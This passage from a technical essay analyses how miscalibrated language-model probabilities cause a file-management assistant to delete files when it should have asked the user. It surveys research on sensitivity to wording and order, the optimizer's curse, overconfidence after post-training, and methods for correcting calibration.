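In the second row, the gain seems to exceed the cost of 3, so the assistant asks, which leaves the woman 1.5 worse off on average. By Good's theorem, the third row is impossible for a coherent agent that is free to ignore the answer. The assistant is still right not to ask there, but it would skip a worthwhile question if asking cost only 1.

Splitting the apparent gain into two parts makes the error easier to see. The first part is the value after the answer minus the value of the best action under the average belief, and by the same theorem it can't be negative. The second part is the value under the average belief minus the value under the present belief, and it is zero for a coherent agent.

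The first part is 1.5 in all three rows. The second part is 0 in the first row, 1.6 in the second and −2.9 in the third. This second part comes entirely from the model giving different probabilities in different prompts, not from anything the woman might say.

This can make an assistant ask less when one might expect it to be more careful. Suppose a model's probability for the harmful goal rises whenever the prompt contains an exchange about deleting files. The extra probability appears only in the beliefs after an answer, so it makes asking look worse.

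An assistant is more likely to ask a needless question when it considers several at once. If each of five worthless questions independently has a 10% chance of seeming worth asking, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. An assistant that picks the question with the highest apparent gain will tend to pick one whose gain it has greatly overestimated.

Potash's questions come close to testing this averaging property. The ones about the parts begin "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check", so the breakdown is the average of what the model would believe after such a check. If a model's average were off by 0.37 in log-odds, Haiku's mean residual, a starting belief of 0.1 would become an average of 0.071 or 0.139. With the posterior after "no" still at 0.5, the apparent gain from asking about the old files would then be 2.9 or −0.4 instead of 1.5. With GPT-6.1 Sol's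 residual of 0.08, the gain would be about 1.9 or 1.1, which wouldn't change the choice. However, a woman's hasty reply is not a reliable check, and beliefs about goals may be off by more or less than beliefs about textile plants.

A program can restore the property in two ways. It can apply Bayes' rule to the model's predictions of her answers, which gives new beliefs that average exactly to the present belief. Or it can use the average of the imagined posteriors as the present belief, which gives the correct gain of 1.5 in every row of the table.

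The second repair can introduce new errors. In the second row it replaces the correct 0.1 with 0.068, so the assistant would value deleting at 6.6 when it is worth 5. A belief of 0.068 is also low enough that the assistant would reject even a question that would settle her goal. The first repair keeps the starting belief, whether or not it is correct, and depends on how well the model predicts people's answers.

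### Training a predictor to be consistent

One could train a model to be consistent instead of repairing its numbers afterwards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design, called Scientist AI, from the nonprofit LawZero. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior given a broad prior and a fixed set of data.

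The data distinguish facts from things people have said. "Clean up the drive" would be recorded as the fact that the woman wrote those words at a certain time. What she wants would be a separate, hidden statement, and the Predictor would have to infer its probability from her words and all the other evidence. Bengio and colleagues expect this distinction to stop the Predictor from merely imitating what people write. The distinction also suits an assistant, whose evidence about a goal is mostly what somebody said.

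The Predictor can answer directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can propose hidden statements, and the Predictor can assign each a probability and average over them. Potash compared these two routes. The training objective measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior and penalises inconsistent probabilities for the hidden statements. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion should therefore raise the penalty. At the minimum of the objective, both routes give the posterior, so they agree.

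Penalizing only disagreement between the direct answer and the breakdown would not be enough, because a model that answered 0.5 to every question about two goals would satisfy the law of total probability but be useless. Training the two to agree could also pull the better answer towards the worse one. This is a real risk for a model like Haiku, whose breakdown was usually the worse of the two when they disagreed badly. The Scientist AI objective avoids this in principle, because the data determine the posterior that both should reach.

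So far the case for the design is mathematical. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior for statements that somebody could in principle observe or deduce. They class people's intentions as unobservable, and for unobservable statements they argue informally for a weaker claim, that the Predictor can determine whether the posterior lies within a given range. That would be enough for the drive assistant, whose decision depends only on whether the probability of the harmful goal is above 0.075. But the posterior itself can be wrong if the prior is bad or the data contain too little information about what people want.

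Bengio and colleagues also give requirements for sorting raw text into facts and reported claims, but not a finished algorithm, and they accept that a Predictor in practice will never be exactly consistent. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. As one experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an ordinary language model with their objective and data. Running Potash's test before and after the fine-tuning would show whether it makes the two routes agree, and measuring the answers' error against the truth would show whether they also become more accurate.

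This training assumes that every statement is either true or false, but a statement about a person's goals, such as "she wants only duplicates removed", may be neither if she hasn't yet thought about it. The Predictor could still estimate what she would say if asked, which has a definite answer once somebody asks her.

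## Probabilities that change with wording and order

The probability that the woman wants only duplicates removed should depend on what she said and did, not on how a developer phrases the question about her. Bayes' rule meets this requirement, and because it multiplies likelihoods together, the order of her remarks doesn't affect the result. A language model's answer can also change with features of the prompt that carry no information about her. In the drive example, a shift of −0.315 in the log-odds of the harmful goal lowers its probability from 0.1 to 0.075, and any larger shift in that direction makes the assistant delete the files instead of asking.

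Early studies found that changes in wording and order could have very large effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes work from 2022 in which reordering the worked examples in a prompt changed accuracy greatly. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which performance varied by 13% to 85% with the order of the answer options. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in details such as spacing and capital letters. Some of these effects are much smaller in recent models. The recent measurements cover facts, forecasts and classification, but not what a person wants.

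### Rewording the question

*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a language model to label work tasks by their exposure to automation, and tests whether rewording the instructions changes the labels. GPT-5.4 rewrote the instructions three times, keeping every definition and threshold but changing the wording, sentence structure and order of sections. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then labelled 1,000 tasks under each version. Its exposed-or-not labels differed from the original ones for 11.3%, 13.0% and 15.7% of tasks. A label changes only when the model's judgment crosses a boundary, and the same is true of the choice between deleting and asking.

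The effect looks smaller in forecasts by a stronger model. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that breaks a forecast into factors and gives each a likelihood ratio. Over five runs, the system often described the same factor in different words. With GPT-5.4, the log likelihood ratios for one factor had a standard deviation of 0.074. If these are natural logarithms, that is about a quarter of the shift needed to flip the drive decision. However, the descriptions of a factor all pushed the forecast in the same direction in only 86% of cases.

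In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) measured how wording and order affect a whole posterior. In 24 invented scenarios with three possible states, paraphrasing the prompt kept the posterior within a preset distance of the original in 94% of cases for one small OpenAI model and 100% for another. Putting the same evidence before the definitions of the states lowered these figures to 71% and 81%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may be out of date. Still, a developer who tests only paraphrases could miss the larger effect of order.

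Some differences in wording carry information. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated user gave nine open models a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The models adopted it more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. A calculator reading is better evidence than a belief, so part of that gap may be reasonable. Similarly, an assistant should give more weight to "the drive reports 3% free" than to "I think the drive is nearly full". A fair test therefore has to keep the information fixed and change only the wording.

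### The order of the listed goals

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested models on about 14,000 four-option exam questions, putting the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Averaged over four ways of prompting, the gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions was 20.7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 4.4 points for GPT-5.2. Telling the models to think step by step usually narrowed this gap. With DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode on, its accuracy was nearly the same in every position.

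Option order matters much less than it used to, at least in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step prompting, compared with 3.6 in English.

A test of accuracy can also miss errors that matter to an assistant. Suppose listing a goal first adds 0.4 to its log-odds. The harmful goal then gets a probability of 0.142 when it is listed first and 0.069 when it is listed second. Space is the most probable goal in both orders, so measured accuracy doesn't change, but the assistant asks when the harmful goal is first and deletes when it is second.

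*SCOPE* (2025) found that several older models favoured the first option and others the last. The direction matters because the order of a list of goals is often not random. REVOIR's list of readings, for example, starts with the most plausible. If the scoring prompt keeps that order and the model favours the first option, it will consistently give too much probability to the leading goal and too little to an unlikely but harmful goal further down the list.

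Order can also decide a comparison between two goals. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two older models judge pairs of answers repeatedly. The answer shown first won most of the verdicts on 21 of 29 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on 17 of 29 for GPT-4.1-mini, though the second result could easily be chance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, says that this bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality.

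In a pairwise tournament like GOOD's with only two goals, a flipped verdict moves the probability of the harmful goal from 0.25 to 0.75. An assistant using 0.25 would ask the woman, and one using 0.75 would leave the drive alone. If the comparison were run in both orders and the verdicts disagreed, counting both would give 0.5, which at least shows that the model can't separate the goals.

### The order of the evidence

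The best recent test is by Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug raises a gene's activity, and ten experimental results, one compelling and nine neutral. They put the compelling result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, kept the others in the same order, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

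The effect of order is measured as the belief when the compelling result came first minus the average belief when it came later. In log-odds, the difference was 0.16 for Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning, −0.01 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.06 for Claude Opus 5 (converted from the reported decibans, each equal to 0.23 in log-odds). The negative figure for Opus means that the result counted slightly more when it came later. Qwen's difference, the largest of the three, is half of what would flip the drive decision.

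These are averages over 768 cases, so large shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. The test is also easy, because the one strong result is moved among neutral results that don't conflict with it. In a second test, Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with its mirror image and checked whether the two together moved the belief by the sum of their separate effects. The average discrepancy was 0.06 in log-odds for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.36 for Opus 5 and 1.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning. The effects should add up only if the results are independent, and two opposite results from the same kind of experiment might reasonably make a reader doubt both. Still, an assistant that updates after each of the woman's remarks could reach a different posterior from one that considers them all at once.

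*Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared how a language model and a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, responded to the same observations in different orders. The Gaussian process always reached the same final state, but the language model could end up with different beliefs depending on the order.

In a conversation, though, the order of remarks can be evidence of what the user wants. A user who says "Keep everything" and then "actually, delete the old files" has changed their mind, and the reverse order would mean they want the files kept. A developer testing an assistant for order effects should shuffle only remarks whose order doesn't matter, or keep the time of each remark in the prompt.

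### Formatting, length and raw log-probabilities

Formatting can still matter a great deal. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* found that changing the character that separates worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 percentage points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models on seven tasks with five prompt templates, collecting 140,000 answers. Sensitivity differed sharply between the models, and much of the effect on accuracy came from answers that a program couldn't read. A developer can detect these failures and ask the model again. If the program instead records an unreadable probability for the harmful goal as zero, the calculation ignores that goal and the assistant deletes the files.

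Adding irrelevant text can also change the probabilities. Dixon added an irrelevant administrative sentence to 12 scenarios, and separately replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one. In both models, the irrelevant sentence moved the answer probabilities a little over a quarter as far as the contradictory evidence did, although the intervals are wide.

A more basic problem with scoring whole sentences by their token probabilities is that longer sentences tend to score lower, which is one reason Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoided such scoring in REVOIR. Suppose a developer bases the prior for each goal on the probability the model gives to a written description of it. The description "she wants only the duplicates removed and everything else left alone" might have ten more tokens than "she wants space", each with a probability of one half. Those extra tokens lower the longer description's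 probability by a factor of about 1,000, however likely the goal is. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens reduces this effect, but the resulting score is no longer a probability.

Phrasing affects an answer's probability, as length does. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewrote the answer options in exam questions and kept the most probable version of each. In the cases it reports in detail, the log-likelihoods rose by roughly 1.5 to 1.8. Correct and wrong options gained almost equally, so the gap between them typically changed by less than 0.3. That is a small change for an exam, but if these are natural logarithms, it could nearly flip the drive decision.

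Asking the model for a judgment, as REVOIR does, may work better than using sentence probabilities when the text is untidy, such as a hurried message full of typos. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) found that, with large enough models, prompting can be more robust than sentence probabilities when the sentences are unlike the model's usual style.

Dixon's results suggest the opposite. On 200 records about financial markets, the probabilities a model assigned to set phrases identified the right category 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the probabilities that the same model wrote out. But Dixon used a fixed list of phrases and added together the probabilities of those with the same meaning, as one might do with "free up space" and "make room". Scoring a few set phrases avoids much of the trouble of scoring whatever a user types.

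### How often wording changes the choice

Suppose the log-odds that a model gives to the harmful goal varies from one wording to the next, following a bell curve centred on the right value with standard deviation s. The chance that a wording leads the assistant to delete is

P(delete) = Φ(−0.315 / s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With s = 0.2, about 6% of wordings lead to deletion. With s = 0.5, about 26% do.

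Both values of s are illustrative, since these studies didn't measure wording noise for goals, but neither seems unrealistic. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, GPT-5.4's forecasts had an average standard deviation of 0.041 across repeated runs. That would be about 0.46 in log-odds for a probability near 10%, and 0.16 for one near 50%. Potash's rewording noise ranged from 0.16 to 0.64, though this is for the gap between two answers rather than a single answer.

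Deleting instead of asking leaves the woman worse off by 1 on average, so the larger noise makes her worse off by only about 0.26 per request. But it raises her chance of losing her files from zero to about 2.6%. If a company uses one wording for all its users, there is a 26% chance that this wording leads the assistant to delete the files in every case like hers.

### Picking the best of many plans

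Noisy estimates can do harm even if they are too high as often as too low. An assistant tends to overestimate the value of the best-looking of several plans, just as it tends to overrate the most promising of several questions. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this overestimation the *optimizer's curse*.

Suppose the assistant considers ten clean-up plans, each with a true value of 5, and estimates each plan's value with a separate prompt. The errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. (Wording noise of 0.2 in log-odds is enough to give the value of deleting a standard deviation of about 0.9.) Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 6.5. If asking is worth 6 and the assistant knows this, a single plan would wrongly look better than asking 16% of the time, and at least one of the ten would do so 82%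 of the time.

REVOIR can have this problem because it proposes several actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It chooses among questions the same way, and it estimates each question's value by picking the best action after each simulated answer. So the estimates for both acting and asking may be too high, and the net effect depends on how many candidates each side has and how noisy their scores are.

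The curse is weaker if the assistant calculates every plan's value from the same stored posterior. An error in that posterior moves the values of similar plans up or down together, so choosing the best of them doesn't select for the error. The assistant can also score the winning plan again in a fresh prompt and use only the new score. In the example, the new score would exceed the value of asking only 16% of the time, however many plans the assistant had considered. This works only if the second error is independent of the first. If something in the plan's description inflated the first score, it will probably inflate the new one too.

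A developer can also shrink each estimate towards the average estimate for all the plans. If the plans' true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway to the average. A plan estimated at 6.5 when the average is 5 would then count as 5.75, and the assistant would ask.

### Averaging over wordings and orders

The obvious way to reduce noise from wording is to ask the question in several ways and average the probabilities. A developer can't rely on finding one good wording instead. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared six wording features across 50 prompts for judging answers, and none of the features consistently increased agreement between models.

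Repeating a prompt can reduce sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of wording. The noise is sometimes large. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models running locally gave probabilities that differed by an average of 8 to 10 percentage points between two answers to the same prompt. But in *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from experimental data, and two similar prompts could produce different results even when each produced nearly the same result every time.

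Correcting for order effects requires a balanced set of orders. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses 2n orders for n options, so that each option appears equally often in each position. Two orders are enough for two goals. If coming first always adds 0.4 to a goal's log-odds, averaging the two answers, 0.069 and 0.142, on the log-odds scale recovers exactly 0.1. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.106, which is slightly too high and here favours asking. With longer lists, however, averaging probabilities has the advantage that if the probabilities in each answer sum to one, their averages do too, while averaging each goal's log-odds separately can break additivity.

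The measured benefit of averaging over orders varies a lot. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) averaged two small models' predictions over different orders of the evidence on 3,059 factual questions. This raised the log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. On exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of eight worked examples raised Qwen's accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could be chance. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so averaged predictions can't have a worse log score than single orders have on average. A small gain in log score therefore doesn't show that the averaged probabilities are right.

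Averaging over n independent wordings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n, but it does not reduce any error that all the wordings share. The table gives the chance that the assistant deletes the files when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A shared error of −0.2 means every wording understates the log-odds of the harmful goal by 0.2, on top of its own noise.

| Wordings averaged | No shared error | Shared error of −0.2 | Shared error of −0.4 |
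|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 41% | 57% |
| 4 | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 18% | 75% |

In the last column, averaging makes the decision worse because the shared error is already large enough to cause the wrong choice, and averaging removes noise that occasionally pushed the estimate back over the threshold. Paraphrases that one model writes from one original question probably share some of its slant, so averaging sixteen of them may remove less noise than the table suggests. Overconfidence can be a shared error too. If a model pushes small probabilities towards zero under every wording, averaging produces a more stable number that is still too close to zero.

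## Overconfidence after post-training

A language model trained only to predict the next word is often well calibrated on factual questions, but it tends to become overconfident after post-training. OpenAI reported this for GPT-4 in 2023, but developers no longer seem to publish such figures. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The recent evidence therefore comes mostly from outside researchers who test small open models on facts and mathematics. Only a few studies concern what people choose or prefer.

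### Expected calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gives each answer one of three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the share of answers in its row and adds them up:

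0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105

Real tests usually sort the answers into ten bins, and the result depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end.

A low ECE can be misleading. This model got 73 answers right, so if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.73, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

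ECE also measures gaps in percentage points, so large relative errors in small probabilities barely affect it. If a model assigns a harmful goal a probability of 0.001 when the correct figure is 0.01, the error adds less than 0.01 to ECE but makes the estimate of the prevented loss ten times too small.

### The same models before and after

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a post-trained version. The last two columns, calculated from their counts, show how often an answer was wrong when its confidence was at least 0.95:

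| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Wrong at 0.95 or above, base | Wrong at 0.95 or above, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 4% | 23% |

If probabilities for goals were this overconfident, the drive assistant would often delete when it should ask. A probability of 0.95 for space leaves 0.05 for the harmful goal, which is below the threshold of 0.075, so the assistant deletes. But if answers at that level of confidence are wrong at least 11% of the time, the risk is above the threshold and the assistant should ask.

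The exact sizes need some caution. Confidence here is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, which is usually higher than the probability of the whole answer. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about accuracy, which falls by 8 to 11 points after post-training in the main table but rises for every model listed in the breakdown by dataset. Both tables show a large increase in ECE, so the direction of the effect seems reliable.

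Asking a model the same question repeatedly would not expose most of its confident errors. Huang and colleagues took the questions that a post-trained model had confidently got wrong and sampled ten more answers to each. The model repeated the same wrong answer in 68% of cases.

### Which kind of training does it

Comparing a base model with its released version can't show which stage of post-training causes the overconfidence. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested Tülu 3, a model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers published every intermediate version. Its post-training stages include direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

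| Version | Wrong, confidence at least 0.95 | Right, confidence at least 0.95 | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13% |

A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers, and only the base version meets that standard. Each post-training stage adds both confident errors and confident correct answers. RLVR increased the number of confident errors by 37% but hardly changed the share of confident answers that were wrong. This evidence, which comes from one family of models, suggests that instruction tuning and DPO cause most of the overconfidence.

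There is less evidence on RLHF itself. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) applied RLHF to two models that had already had some post-training. On school mathematics problems, ECE rose from 0.122 to 0.178 for Gemma 2 and from 0.429 to 0.512 for Qwen 2.5. Accuracy fell by 3 and 7 points respectively, which would account for more than half of each increase in ECE even if confidence had not changed.

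Instruction tuning doesn't always harm calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction tuning, to Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.163 to 0.034. They attribute the improvement to the fine-tuning objective, which is to match the frequencies in the training data. This helps only if those frequencies are right, and ordinary instruction data may consist largely of confident replies.

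The same experiment offers weaker support for Xie and colleagues' claim that reward-based training causes overconfidence. More reinforcement learning lowered ECE to 0.135, and DPO lowered it to 0.117. They attribute both decreases to higher accuracy, since AUROC barely changed after reinforcement learning and fell after DPO.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its average confidence, measured from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy rose even more, from 27.5% to 42.5%, and ECE fell. Their evidence that RLVR adds to overconfidence comes from a measure that includes only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across five sets of problems. (By their formula this measure can't exceed ECE,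 but the reported values often do, so it may be an average over the overconfident bins only.) When the model stated its confidence in words, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363, so their evidence of added overconfidence applies only to token probabilities.

Models with a lot of reasoning training are not always worse calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to say how likely the guess was to be close. Average ECE was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. The groups differ in more than their training, but the result is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning means worse calibration.

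A probability's reliability can also depend on when it is read. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned about a question, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better afterwards. A developer who reads a goal probability from the first token may therefore get a less reliable figure.

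### Proposed causes

The reward model is one possible cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models used in RLHF often score confident replies higher whether or not they are correct. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work that traces the bias to users, who prefer replies that sound certain. This bias would explain overconfidence after RLHF and DPO, but not after RLVR, where a program checks the answer and sounding confident doesn't raise the reward.

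For RLVR, the likelier cause is the one that Wagner and Abend described, that the best policy puts all its probability on a single reply. Ma, Wen and colleagues prove this for training without a term that rewards variety. DPO has a related problem. Its loss for a pair of replies is

loss = ln(1 + exp(−m))

where m measures how far training has raised the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The loss is 0.127 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4, and it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the two replies apart, even when the model has no knowledge that would favour either.

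Grading may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues about tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. On such a test, a model that is 25% sure expects 0.25 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would have a positive expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. This explains why models guess, but not why their probabilities are wrong, since a model could guess and still report 25%. The argument may apply better to whether an assistant asks its user a question before acting. If training gives no credit for asking, the assistant will learn to act without asking.

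Prompts for instruction-tuned models usually mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant, and this chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six base models with their released versions on exam questions. Post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points without the chat format, and adding the format raised it by another 2.7 points. They attribute the larger increase to instruction tuning, but released models have usually been through preference training too.

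Huang and colleagues also attribute overconfidence more to the changed weights than to the chat format, but their counts of confident errors suggest that the format is important. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 108 after post-training without the chat format, and 637 with it. The changed weights alone account for 15% of the extra errors in LLaMA-3-8B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 51% in Mistral-7B. Perhaps the format mainly raises the confidence of already very confident answers above 0.95, which would affect these counts more than it affects average ECE.

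Part of the format's effect comes from whether the answer is presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as the user's, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average for the "own" answers, and confidence on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" was 27 points higher. An assistant that proposes deleting the old files and then asks the model whether this plan will please the woman is also asking the model to judge its own answer. It might get a more cautious answer by presenting the plan as somebody else's.

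*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that a small group of components in instruction-tuned models produces high stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Changing only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. The paper suggests that post-training strengthens these components, but it didn't compare them with those in base models.

### What overconfidence does to the decision

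A simple model of overconfidence multiplies log-odds by a factor k greater than 1, which is the same as raising the odds to the power k. In the drive example, the true odds are 9 to 1 that the woman wants space. With k = 1.5, the overconfident odds are 27 to 1.

| k | Odds for space | Probability of the harmful goal | Prevented loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 0.25 | 10 | Ask |
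| 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 | 4 | Ask |
| 1.14 | 12.3 to 1 | 0.075 | 3 | Tie |
| 1.5 | 27 to 1 | 0.036 | 1.4 | Delete |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 0.012 | 0.5 | Delete |

A factor above about 1.14 makes the assistant delete the files. Underconfidence of the same kind doesn't change the choice, because a factor below 1 can raise the harmful goal's probability no higher than 0.5, and the assistant asks at any probability from 0.075 to 0.7.

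A factor of 1.5 is not extreme. Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Multiplying the log-odds of 79% by about 1.5 gives 88%. This conversion is rough because it uses averages over many questions and models.

With k = 1.5, the assistant deletes without asking whenever the true probability of the harmful goal is below about 0.16. Just below that point, asking would have been better by 3.3, compared with 1 in the original example.

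Sharpening does even more harm when the dangerous goal is rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance that deletion would do damage of 400. Asking still prevents an expected loss of 4, as before, and is still right. But sharpening by a factor of 1.5 lowers the model's probability to about 0.1% and its estimate of the prevented loss to 0.4, a tenth of the correct value. In the original example, the same factor left more than a third.

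If a model reports a zero probability of harm, the estimated loss that deferring would prevent is also zero, however high the stakes. Suppose a deletion has a 2% chance of causing damage of 4,000, so that deferring would prevent an expected loss of 80. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% would report the chance as 0%, which reduces that estimate to zero.

When the value of an action can vary continuously, overconfidence makes the assistant's bell curve too narrow. Take an action with an expected value of 1 and the noisy human from the off-switch game, with β = 1. Numerical integration of π(U)U over the bell curve gives these incentives to defer:

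| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action is harmful | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | −0.23 |
| 1.4 | 24% | about 0 |
| 2 | 31% | +0.21 |

An assistant can have the correct expected value for an action and still act when it should defer, solely because it is too sure of that value. For example, if its belief has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it should have one of 2, it will act, although deferring would be better by 0.21.

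### Repairing the probabilities

The simplest repair is to rescale the numbers. If a developer knows that a model's factor is 1.5, dividing its log-odds by 1.5 turns 0.036 back into 0.1. But a single factor doesn't fit every question. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When models had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, their average stated chance of success was 34%, but the true chance was under 10%. A correction large enough for such questions would worsen the underconfidence on easy ones.

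The result of rescaling also depends on how the goals are divided. With more than two goals, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/k and then normalises. If the sharpened probability of 0.964 for space is split equally among three harmless goals, then with k = 1.5 the harmful goal's corrected probability is 0.072 instead of 0.1, and the assistant still deletes the files. Rescaling can't correct a reported probability of zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

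A more elaborate repair is to train a small separate network to predict whether a model's answer is right from the model's token probabilities. Ma, Wen and colleagues tried this after RLVR. It lowered ECE only from 0.370 to 0.363 on the 2024 competition problems, and it raised the average ECE across five sets of problems from 0.248 to 0.271.

Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning did much better in Xie and colleagues' experiment, lowering ECE to 0.034 and raising AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. It also made the model's behaviour easier to adjust. They had a program look up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's look-up rate only from 25% to 31%, but increased the fine-tuned model's from 2% to 84%. If an assistant's goal probabilities are as sharpened as the original model's,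 raising its threshold for acting will do little to make it more careful. However, the fine-tuning data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the result doesn't show how well the fine-tuning works on new tasks.

Ma, Wen and colleagues instead change the reinforcement learning itself. Their method, DCPO, has the model write an answer and then state its confidence, with a separate reward for each. The first reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The second depends on how close the stated confidence is to a target that combines whether this answer was correct with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.435 before training, 0.372 after ordinary RLVR and 0.128 after DCPO. DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR. An earlier method that includes a penalty for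 poor calibration in a single reward had an ECE of 0.139, but its accuracy was about 4 points lower.

DCPO's confidence reward, as printed, has a flaw. It uses the absolute distance from the target, so the best report is the target's median, not its average. Suppose 70% of attempts are right, the model can't tell which, and the target gives equal weight to its two parts. The target is then 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one, so the best report is 0.85. With squared distance, the best report would be 0.7. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows more generally that some rewards favour overconfidence and others underconfidence, and that trained models tend to follow their reward's bias.

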